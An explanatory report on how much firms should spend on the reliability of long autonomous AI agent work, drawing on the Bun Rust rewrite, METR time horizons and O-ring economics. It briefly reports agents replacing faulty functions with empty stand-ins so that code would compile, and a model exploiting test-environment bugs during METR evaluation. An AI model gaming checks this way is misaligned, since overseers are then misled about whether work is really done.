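# The economics of reliability in long autonomous AI work

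## What long autonomous AI tasks are worth and how money is spent on errors

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many actions of its own, such as running code, editing files or using websites. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), adds that an agent acts for a principal, the person or firm whose goals it pursues. A long-horizon task would take a skilled person hours, days or longer and has many dependent steps, so an early mistake can spoil all the work that builds on it. An agent's reliability is the probability that it completes a given task correctly each time someone asks.

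An agent that fails halfway through a week's worth of work has usually wasted the cost of the attempt. It may also have deleted a database or delivered work that looks finished but isn't. The companies that build and use agents can pay to make such failures rarer or less harmful, or to catch them in time. How much they should spend depends on the stakes and on how much the spending improves the odds.

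### One task from instruction to acceptance

In May 2026 the engineer Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the job in unusual detail. Sumner is not neutral, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes Claude, the model that did the work.

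Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and memory bugs kept appearing in it. It moved to Rust because Rust's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, rejects many of those bugs.

Before the rewrite, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a porting guide. Other agents went through the data structures and recorded how long each piece of memory had to remain valid. Sumner tried the procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began disrupting one another's work with commands that shelve or discard unsaved changes, so he told Claude to ban those commands in the instructions.

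At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. In a typical loop, one copy wrote or fixed code, two others looked for reasons why it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the code change but not the writer's reasoning. When all the code had been written, none of it ran, and the compiler listed about 16,000 errors. The copies were told to get everything to compile, and they started replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which would have compiled. Accepting a stand-in would have been a silent failure, meaning that someone accepts failed work as a success. Sumner added a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

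Sumner used Bun's existing tests to decide whether to accept the new code, since they work regardless of the language Bun is written in. They make almost 1.4 million checks on one Linux system alone. He merged the code after 11 days, when every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. The work had cost about $165,000 at list prices by then. He guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the rewrite by hand. Such guesses tend to be low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate for a manual rewrite can turn into two years or more.

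The tests missed some regressions (things that used to work and then broke). Sumner counts 19 known ones, all since fixed. In one, a line that updated the development server's records sat inside an assertion, a built-in sanity check. Zig runs such a line in every build of the program, but Rust drops it from release builds, the ones people use, so the feature worked only in testing builds. Anthropic nonetheless put the Rust version into Claude Code, its coding product, in June. Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy of Claude Code, which contained the number of a Bun version not yet released to the public.

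### How long a task can an agent manage?

The usual yardstick comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, runs the agent six times on each, and fits a curve of success against human time. In its simplest form the curve is

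p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success drops, and h is the 50% horizon, the length at which the curve crosses one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve crosses 0.8. In Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), a simple model of how success falls with length puts it at about a third of the 50% figure.

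The time horizon measures task length by how long a human would take, and agents usually finish faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again can help with a task from the mixed group but not with one it always fails, and a user can't tell from the average which kind of task they have.

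Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger task set. Claude Opus 4.6, released the following month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) lists that model's horizon as "at least 16 hours".

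Horizons are hard to measure at the top of the scale. To estimate one, METR needs tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't, but the best models now solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remain to set an upper limit on the estimate. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same set-up, and its horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those runs.

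METR published a new round of measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on public models and their use in AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Coding continues to improve exponentially, but judgment lags. When models designed evaluations for METR staff, the staff found none of them useful. The 12-hour and 16-hour figures come from the older task set.

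METR does not report a 99% horizon, though 99% is closer to the reliability many businesses would want. METR explains that measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks would skew the result.

METR's benchmark probably overstates how reliable agents are for the purpose of spending decisions. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and, as Witkin stresses in *Against the METR graph*, METR itself acknowledges that few of them penalize mistakes. Results inside companies are worse. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to customers. In *The Most Important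 Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from such data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, compared with about four hours on METR's chart. The 16-minute figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve. These factors probably don't explain the whole gap, so a firm deciding what to spend on errors should start from success rates on its own work.

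Agents got through three engineer-years of work on Bun partly because the job was less "long" than it looks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and much of a line-by-line port splits up by file in the same way. The shared compiler errors and tangled dependencies were harder to split up, but the agents could use the tests to find their mistakes there. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Cotra's essay, mentions other very well-specified jobs, such as writing a C compiler, where agents did weeks or months of human work, more than their time horizons would suggest.

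### What the work is worth

Revenue gives a first idea of scale. Reuters reported that Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). Axios reported that OpenAI's was near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026). Both figures are unaudited and come from unnamed sources. OpenAI's needs particular caution because The Business Times had reported a run rate of just over $40 billion only six weeks earlier. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, according to Newsroom America, so audited accounts should replace its figure.

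These sums are what customers pay, and they mix long agent work with chat subscriptions and short requests. The work can be worth much more to customers than they pay for it. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October. Asked in separate questions what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, researchers gave median answers of 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same figures, gives the number of staff surveyed as 101. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. All of these respondents work for companies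 that sell AI, and they were answering surveys and informal polls with nothing of their own at stake, so their answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of what they would pay.

Customers can also get much less than they pay for, because a failed run costs as much as a successful one. METR tried to compare agents with people using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the resulting measure, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an agent and a human deliver the same improvement. To estimate human costs, METR interviewed two of the volunteers and had an AI model estimate the effort behind past improvements. This gave roughly $2,500 for each one-percent speedup, a figure METR calls very uncertain. METR then gave six AI models the same task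 with up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. When METR checked the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, it found no real progress, yet a seller would still count the cost of those runs as revenue.

Doing the Bun rewrite by hand would have cost about $900,000, more than five times the $165,000 bill, assuming three engineer-years of 2,000 hours each at the $150 an hour that METR used in that exercise. But Sumner writes that his team would never have done it by hand, so the value of the port is whatever a more stable Bun is worth to the people who depend on it, which nobody has priced. Shahidi and colleagues expect such cases to be common, with cheap agents taking on work that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

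### Where money spent on errors goes

Error reduction is spending that makes a failure less likely, such as further training of the model or repeated attempts at the task. Sumner's porting guide and his three-file trial were error reduction. Mitigation makes a failure less harmful, through backups, restricted permissions or the ability to undo actions. The ban on destructive commands restricted what the agents could do to one another's work, and Sumner merged the Rust code well before he was willing to put it in a numbered release. Verification means checking finished or partly finished work before relying on it, as the reviewing agents and the test suite did. One expense can serve two of these purposes. Review also helped reduce errors, because when a reviewer kept finding the same mistake, Sumner changed the instructions that produced it.

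The people who pay for a task may not be the ones who benefit from it. The developer builds the AI system, the user runs it, and a third party is anyone else the result affects. With Bun, Anthropic was the developer and, because it owned Bun, also the user. The third parties were the programmers and companies whose software runs on Bun, which people download over 22 million times a month, and they had no say in how many reviewers checked each change.

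### The basic spending rule

Shahidi and colleagues do not expect consumers to demand perfect agents, any more than they demand perfect human ones. A short calculation shows why that can be sensible. Let V be the value of a completed task, and L the failure loss, the cost of a failed task beyond the money spent on the attempt. Let p(x) be the probability of success after spending x on error reduction. The expected return is

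p(x)V − (1 − p(x))L − x.

Collecting the terms in p(x) turns this into p(x)(V + L) − L − x. A success earns V and also avoids L, so each extra point of probability is worth one percent of V + L. Spending should go on until the last dollar brings back exactly a dollar:

p′(x)(V + L) = 1,

where p′(x) is the gain in probability from one more dollar. This assumes that returns diminish, so that early dollars do more than late ones. If even the first dollar brings back less than a dollar, the right amount to spend is nothing.

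Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that spending $500 raises the chance of success from 80% to 95%. If V + L is $12,000, the extra 15 percentage points are worth $1,800, so the user gains $1,300 after paying the $500. If V + L is $240, they are worth only $36, and the user loses $464. The spending breaks even when V + L is about $3,300.

The best amount to spend depends on how p(x) behaves beyond the first $500. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each $500 cuts the remaining failures to a quarter, so the first $500 lowers the failure rate from 20% to 5% and the next lowers it to 1.25%. At stakes of $12,000, the best amount is then about $680, which leaves a failure rate of 3%. At $120,000, it is about $1,500, which leaves 0.3%. Ten times the stakes justify only a little more than twice the spending, because errors stay cheap to remove on this curve. If no amount of money can remove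 some errors, the curve flattens early and extra spending achieves little.

Mitigation reduces L, the loss from a failure. At 80% success, a backup that cuts this loss from $2,000 to $500 saves an average of $300 per task. At 95% it saves only $75, so a firm that has already paid for a reliable agent has less reason to buy the backup. Verification saves money by catching failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, while they are still cheap to repair.

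The answer also depends on whose losses L includes. A user who counts only their own $240 loss will skip the $500 improvement, even if a failure would cost third parties another $11,760, for a total loss of $12,000.

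## The case for heavy spending on reliability

A user with $12,000 at stake gains by paying $500 to raise the chance of success from 80% to 95%, because the increase is worth $1,800 on average. The case for heavy spending rests on this calculation and on the claims that long-horizon tasks tend to have high stakes and that every improvement in the agent helps many times over, because the agent has to get each step right.

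### How small errors multiply

Suppose a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability q. Suppose also that errors at different steps are independent and that any one of them ruins the task. The chance of success is then

P = q^n.

An agent with a per-step success rate of q = 0.99 completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Raising q to 0.999 improves its success rate on a one-step task by just 0.9 percentage points, but raises its success rate on the 100-step task to 90%.

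A small percentage gain in q raises P by about n times that percentage. Economists call this multiple the elasticity of P with respect to q. With 100 steps, a 0.1% gain in q raises the chance of success by about 10%. Larger gains compound, so a 1% gain multiplies that chance by 2.7.

Longer tasks also require a lower error rate per step. To have a 90% chance of finishing a 100-step task, an agent can average no more than about one error per 950 steps. For a 1,000-step task, the limit is about one per 9,500.

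The value of an improvement rises with task length only up to a point. For a task worth $10,000 with no further loss from failure, raising q from 0.990 to 0.991 is worth $10 if the task has one step, $92 if it has ten and $389 if it has 100. If it has 1,000 steps, the same improvement is worth about 75 cents, because the agent almost always fails either way. A firm that wants the 1,000-step task done has to cut errors roughly tenfold before it sees much return. For very long tasks, light spending on reliability can be the worst choice, since it costs money and the task still fails.

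The formula is only as accurate as its step count and its value of q. Agents repair many of their own mistakes, so q must be the probability that a step is correct after any repairs. Such repairs allowed the Bun rewrite to succeed despite thousands of compiler errors.

### The O-ring theory

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a theory of production on the same multiplication. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer considers a firm whose product requires n tasks. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives the worker's task on average. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a small flaw every time that takes 5% off its value. Expected output is

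E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B,

where k is capital, α sets how much capital contributes, and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, if nobody makes a mistake. Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent and that a firm can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones.

Because the qualities multiply, improving one task is worth more when the others go well. Suppose a firm can raise a weak task's success rate from 50% to 90%. If the remaining tasks all go right 90% of the time, the whole product's chance of success rises by 36 percentage points. If they all go right only 30% of the time, it rises by 12 points. Firms with good workers therefore bid the most for other good workers, and people of similar skill end up working together. Kremer calculates that halving the quality of two tasks cuts both output and the reward for quality in every other task by 75%.

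The economist David Autor applied this idea to automation in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes. When a machine makes some steps of a process more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. Similarly, fixing one weakness in a single AI agent is worth more once the others are gone. In a long task, the first improvements may therefore achieve little and later ones a great deal, which complicates the basic spending rule's assumption that early spending achieves more than later spending. A firm that judges by its first results may give up too soon.

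Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers can spot a defective item and stop working on it. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. The best workers belong at the end of such a process, because a late mistake destroys more finished work. For an agent, this would mean adding reliability at the last steps before delivery. That works only if someone catches the early mistakes, because an early error that nobody notices wastes everything built on it.

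One reason to be careful when applying the theory to agents is that Kremer's n counts the places where something can go wrong, not the commands an agent issues. Splitting a job into smaller motions doesn't add any such places. Kremer points out that a waiter's work can count as one task with a q of 0.97, or as three (order, food and bill) with a q of about 0.99 each.

Some work doesn't fit the theory at all. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Jones distinguishes O-ring jobs from "foolproof" ones, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. An agent that sorts thousands of separate documents is closer to a foolproof job, because each mistake affects only one document. The case for heavy spending applies to work in which the steps depend on one another.

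### Why small gains can bring sudden adoption

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, find that firms can automate in jumps even when the machines improve smoothly. In their theory, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Automating one task therefore changes whether automating the next is profitable, and a firm may do best to automate several at once.

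Suppose a worker has ten hours for five tasks and does each with a quality of 0.90. The product has a quality of 0.90^5, or 0.59. If a machine takes over one task, the worker has an extra half-hour for each of the other four. If that raises the quality of each to 0.93, the machine needs a quality of only 0.79 to match the old result. The machine can therefore be clearly worse than the person at that task and still be worth using, which is a reason to doubt that firms will always insist on a very reliable machine.

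Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, come closer to describing an autonomous agent. They treat a job as an ordered sequence of steps, all of which someone or something must complete. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person can check the output. AI can also do several steps in a row, which Demirer and colleagues call a chain, and then a person checks only the last one. If the chain fails, the AI starts again. The expected cost in human time is

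cost of a chain = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ),

where t is the time needed for one check at the end. Extending a chain lowers its chance of success but saves a check.

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check AI's work | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

Taken separately, the first two steps are cheaper by hand and the third is cheaper with AI, for a total cost of 35.4. Chaining all three costs 15.6 because each attempt needs only 4 units of checking, even though the chain succeeds 26% of the time and so takes almost four attempts on average.

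A long chain can be the better arrangement even when the agent fails three times out of four, but only if failures do little harm. Demirer and colleagues assume that the AI's attempts cost nothing, that a failed attempt does no damage, and that the final check catches every bad result. If each failed attempt did harm equal to about 7 units of working time, the chain would lose its advantage over the 35.4-unit arrangement. Where failures do serious harm, a firm needs a more reliable agent before it can use long chains.

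The jumps come from switching between arrangements. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of a job with a short, skilled step that is hard for AI and a long, simple step that is easy for it. AI quality, α, is the chance of completing a step of standard difficulty. The simple step succeeds with probability α and the skilled one with probability α^6. Below α = 0.25, the firm uses no AI and the job costs 18. Between 0.25 and about 0.77, it uses AI for the simple step alone. Above 0.77, it has AI do both steps in a chain, and the cost becomes 2/α^7. Raising α from 0.64 to 0.77 saves about half a unit, while raising it by the same amount again, to 0.90, saves more than eight.

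Customers may therefore show little interest in one improvement in reliability but reorganise their work around the next. A developer that averaged over past improvements would then underestimate the value of further reliability.

To test the chaining idea, Demirer and colleagues had to know which steps AI can do, which ones it already does and in what order people do them. They started from O\*NET, a US database of occupations and their tasks, and added human ratings of how much AI could help with each task. Anthropic's data on how people use Claude showed which tasks AI was already doing. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in working order, so they had a language model put them in sequence. They also used a collection of business processes for which practitioners had documented the order of the steps.

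In both sets of data, the steps that AI performs are next to one another much more often than chance would produce. Among similar steps in different workflows, AI is more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it also does. When two workflows have the same share of steps suitable for AI, AI does less of the work in the one where those steps are more scattered.

The earlier version of the paper reports the size of these effects in O\*NET data on roughly 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations. AI was about 12 percentage points more likely to do a task when it also did the task immediately before or after. Comparing only closely similar tasks reduced the difference to 4 or 5 points. The result on scattering was clear under a broad definition of a suitable task but statistically indistinguishable from zero under a strict one.

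These results support chaining but provide little evidence about sudden adoption. Testing for sudden adoption would require following the same firms as AI became more reliable, but the data show only which tasks AI was doing and where those tasks sat in the sequence. Demirer and colleagues did not claim in the earlier version that the relationships were causal. The runs of AI tasks were also short, averaging 1.45 tasks, so they reveal little about whether firms would trust an agent with a hundred dependent steps.

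### How fast should spending grow with value?

High stakes justify more spending on reliability, but how much more depends on how easily money removes errors. Consider a hypothetical task with an initial failure rate of 20%, where the stakes are the value of success plus the loss from failure. If errors are easy to remove, each $1,000 cuts the remaining failure rate by a factor of e, about 2.7. If they are hard to remove, the failure rate after spending x is 20% divided by (1 + x/$1,000), so each further reduction costs more than the last. The spending rule gives these amounts:

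| Errors | Stakes | Best spending | Failure rate left | Share of stakes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to remove | $100,000 | $3,000 | 1% | 3% |
| Easy to remove | $1 million | $5,300 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Hard to remove | $100,000 | $3,500 | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Hard to remove | $1 million | $13,100 | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Spending on reliability rises with the stakes for both easy and hard errors, but less than proportionally. For easy errors, it grows with the logarithm of the stakes, so every tenfold increase in the stakes adds $2,300. For hard errors, it grows roughly with the square root of the stakes. A firm that spends a fixed percentage of each task's value on reliability will therefore overspend on its most valuable tasks, if those tasks start out no harder than the others.

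Tasks with higher stakes are usually harder to begin with, which is much of the case for heavy spending. Suppose the $1 million task is also ten times as long as the $100,000 one, with the same error rate per step. Without spending on reliability, an agent would complete it only about 11% of the time (0.8^10). If spending lowers the error rate at every step along the same two curves, the best amount to spend on easy errors rises from about $3,100 to $7,700. For hard errors, it rises from about $3,600 to $45,000, or from 3.6% to 4.5% of the stakes.

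Whether a valuable task justifies heavy spending on reliability also depends on how many ways it can go wrong and how much each additional dollar reduces errors. A short task worth a million dollars can justify only modest spending because it has few ways to go wrong.

### Are longer tasks worth disproportionately more?

The last example assumed that a task ten times as long is worth ten times as much. This is true if a task's value is the human working time it saves. Supporters of heavy spending argue that the value often rises faster, because delegating a job in pieces also takes human work.

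Suppose a person's time costs $100 an hour, and explaining a task to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. Delegating a one-hour task then saves $50, while delegating a two-hour task in one piece saves $150, three times as much. This disproportionate gain shrinks as tasks get longer. Going from a 20-hour task to a 40-hour one only slightly more than doubles the saving, from $1,950 to $3,950. If very long tasks are worth disproportionately more, there must be another reason. For instance, a half-finished product may be worthless, or a customer may have nobody able to put the pieces together.

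Kremer allows for extra value of this kind when firms choose how complex their products should be. The value per task of a perfect product, B(n), rises with the number of tasks, at least at first, and then levels off. The firm's best choice of n satisfies

−log(q) = B′(n)/B(n).

The left side is approximately the chance of failing one more task, and the right side is the percentage by which that task raises the value of all the others. Kremer concludes that firms with better workers choose more complex products, because mistakes in those products cost more.

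Suppose B(n) grows with the square root of n. The best length is then about 50 tasks at q = 0.99 and about 500 at q = 0.999, and the chance of finishing the job is about 61% in both cases. With better workers, the firm attempts a job ten times as long, and the expected value per task is about 3.2 times as high. If AI works the same way, more reliable agents might not mean fewer failed projects, since customers may respond by giving them longer ones.

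This argument depends on how value rises with length, and the square root used here is only an assumption. A line-by-line port like Bun's probably gains less from length than most long tasks do, because much of the work can be split up by file. Designing a new product probably gains more, because late decisions depend on early ones.

### Will developers pay for reliability unprompted?

The calculations so far cover one task at a time, which understates what a developer can afford. A developer pays once to train a more reliable model and can sell it to every customer. If customers run a million tasks with $1,000 at stake in each, an improvement that prevents one failure per hundred tasks is worth $10 million to them. A developer that captures a fifth of this through higher prices or extra sales would pay up to $2 million for the improvement, more than any single customer would pay.

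This leads to the optimistic claim that commercial incentives will largely be enough to make agents reliable. Customers want agents that can stay on task through a whole job, and an agent that loses track after an hour is of limited use for a job that takes a week. A developer that fixes this can sell more work and use the revenue to fund the next improvement.

The growth in time horizons since 2019 fits this claim, since agents could hardly have managed longer tasks without making fewer fatal errors. But it doesn't show how much developers spent on reliability for its own sake. A model can also reach a longer horizon by learning to do harder things, which developers would want anyway. Developers also have less incentive to prevent failures that hurt third parties, because the people who bear those losses don't choose which model to buy.

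A more basic objection is that customers can only reward reliability they can see. Kremer analyses this problem for workers in the second half of his paper, where workers invest in their skills but employers see only a noisy test score. If θ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill, a worker's pay rises with the score raised to the power nθ. This power is n when the test is perfect (θ = 1) and smaller when it is noisy, because employers then partly ignore a good score and assume that the worker is closer to average. As a result, workers invest too little in their skills, and Kremer finds that education subsidies would help. Low investment can also sustain itself, because being skilled pays less when one's colleagues are unskilled.

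The argument carries over to AI if buyers judge agents by noisy benchmarks. If a developer raises q by 0.1%, the customer's chance of success on a 100-step task rises by about 10%. But if half of the variation in benchmark scores is noise, buyers will pay only about 5% more for the agent, and the developer will invest too little.

Even so, the incentive remains. The number of steps multiplies the effect of whatever information a benchmark provides, so developers can still gain more from reliability in long tasks with a poor benchmark than in short tasks with a perfect one. Customers also learn from experience. A firm that runs 1,000 similar tasks can easily tell an agent that fails 10% of the time from one that fails 5% of the time. Some developers are also their own customers. Anthropic, for example, put the Rust version of Bun into Claude Code, so serious faults would harm it directly.

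Customers learn much less from experience at the high levels of reliability that heavy spending is supposed to achieve. Over 1,000 tasks, an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails about once, while one that succeeds 99.99% of the time will probably not fail at all. Few customers could tell them apart, and even fewer would pay much extra for a difference they hadn't seen. Public measurements don't make up for this, because METR's estimates for the best models are very uncertain and don't include a 99% horizon. Customers also can't count silent failures, because they have accepted them as successes.

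The commercial argument is therefore strongest for failures that are frequent and obvious. Developers have good reason to fix an agent that crashes or gives up halfway through a job, but less reason to pay to remove a rare error that no customer would notice, even when the stakes would justify the expense.

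## The case for light spending and faster deployment

The case for light spending starts with failures that are easy to recover from. When an agent crashes or gives up halfway, the user can often just run it again, and a failed attempt costs little if someone notices it and can undo it. Reliability work built around today's model may also lose its value when a better model arrives, and time spent on it delays both income and what developers learn from real use.

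### When trying again is cheap

Suppose an agent costs $50 per attempt and succeeds half the time, and a $20 check always tells good work from bad. The user pays $70 per attempt and needs two on average, so an accepted result costs $140. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would cut that to $87.50 at the same price per attempt. The better agent is therefore worth at most $42 more per attempt, even though it fails less than half as often.

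An AI agent's attempt at a task can cost much less than human work. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. At the task lengths where they were cheapest, the models ranged from $0.40 to $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks, or roughly $10 per attempt, so nine attempts would cost about as much as the engineer. On two-hour tasks, a single attempt cost as much as the engineer, and retries become less worthwhile as tasks approach the limit of what a model can do. Ord suspects that the chart overstated the prices of OpenAI's models, so the comparison is rough.

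Good design further reduces the losses from failures. Anthropic keeps the log of an agent's session outside the harness, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. If the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last event.

### When the check lets failures through

Suppose the same $20 check passes 10% of failures. Out of 100 attempts, 50 correct results and five wrong ones pass. The user now needs only 1.8 attempts on average to get an accepted result, at a cost of $127, but one accepted result in 11 is wrong. If each silent failure costs $5,000, that adds an average of $455 per accepted result, for a total of about $580.

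In general,

cost per accepted result = (a + c + (1 − p)fL) / (p + (1 − p)f),

where a is the price of an attempt, c the price of a check, p the chance of success, f the share of failures that the check passes, and L the cost of a silent failure. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive a law of this kind as part of a wider theory of what harnesses cost to run.

With the faulty check, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time is worth up to $307 more per attempt, compared with $42 before. A better check that passed only 2% of failures would be worth up to $197 to the user, instead of $20. But when a silent failure costs less than $140, the faulty check is the better buy at the same price, because insisting on a correct result costs more than accepting an occasional wrong one.

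These figures assume that every attempt has a 50% chance of success. If the agent instead always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half, the average success rate is still 50%, but a user who retries until something passes will eventually accept a wrong answer to every impossible task. The average cost rises to $2,885. Stopping after one attempt is usually better, at a cost of $320 per task, although it leaves 45% of the tasks undone.

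Light spending therefore needs a limit on retries. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, looked for the best limit on a set of short programming exercises. They generated 200 solutions to each exercise, accepted the first one that passed the standard tests, and then judged it with a much larger set of tests. An accepted solution earned one point if it was correct and lost between zero and eight if it was wrong. Even when attempts were free, the best limit was often five or fewer. For weak models it could be zero, meaning the user was better off not trying. The models are old and the exercises much shorter than agent work, so the exact limits won't carry over, but the reason for having a limit still applies, since further attempts don't make the check stricter.

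*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. The more attempts a model needed to produce an answer that passed, the more likely that answer was to be wrong. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found that incorrect answers were longer than correct ones in every workload it covered, so failed attempts also tend to cost more. A firm can set its limit by measuring the check's error rate in a pilot, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) does before dividing a budget between attempts and checks.

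### How long a reliability tool stays useful

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capability. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days, but the next 17 leaders, up to June 2026, held first place for a median of about seven weeks. So a tool that makes up for one model's weaknesses may not have long to earn back its cost.

Building such a tool pays if

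F < m × s × (T − d),

where F is the cost of building it, m the number of tasks per week, s the saving per task after the tool's own running costs, T the number of weeks until it becomes obsolete, and d the number of weeks it takes to build.

Suppose a $20,000 tool raises the success rate from 50% to 80% in the retry example. With a perfect check, it saves $52.50 per accepted result, so a firm that needs 100 results a week recovers the cost in about four weeks of use. If the tool takes four weeks to build and becomes obsolete three weeks later, the firm loses money. A firm that needs only 20 results a week would need about 19 weeks of use to recover the cost. With the faulty check, the tool saves about $375 per result, and even the smaller firm recovers the cost in less than three weeks. A short useful life is therefore a good reason to skip the tool when failures are visible, but a much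 weaker one when they are silent and expensive.

Running costs can vary widely with the choice of harness. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the same small model completed the same software task with every harness tested, but the most expensive run cost 139 times as much as the cheapest.

An engineer at Anthropic describes how quickly parts of a harness can become unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long jobs too early, so the harness periodically started a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Claude Opus 4.5, released eight weeks later, largely did not have this problem, so the engineer removed the restarts. The harness also divided the work into short stages, but Opus 4.6, released ten weeks after Opus 4.5, did not need them. With Opus 4.6, a separate agent that checked the work was a waste of money on tasks the model could do reliably alone,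 but it still caught serious omissions in harder ones.

Seven weeks is probably too short an estimate for most tools, though. Epoch counts any increase in the index as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year, or less than two points in seven weeks. The uncertainty range for a single model such as GPT-5 spans about nine points. A new leader may therefore have much the same weaknesses as the old one, and a user doesn't have to switch to it.

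*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested a single agent that had a few basic tools against four elaborate harnesses on 30 machine-learning competitions and 40 scientific research problems, giving each the same model, hardware and time. With every leading model tested, the simple agent did at least as well as the elaborate harnesses. Letting the model run its own code produced by far the largest gain, and no further addition produced a significant one. But the benchmarks reward the best result an agent can reach and don't penalize harmful mistakes, so the results are weak evidence against spending on safeguards.

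Other results make a stronger case for harnesses. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that procedures written for a particular set of puzzle games still improved results, even with GPT-5.6 Sol. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote harnesses for the much weaker GPT-5.4-mini. These harnesses raised its score in all 72 runs, from 0.49 to 0.91 in the best case. The gains shrink as the model using the harness gets stronger, and a harness can disrupt what a strong model already does correctly. A firm that wants to keep using a cheap model has more reason to build a harness, and having AI write it lowers F.

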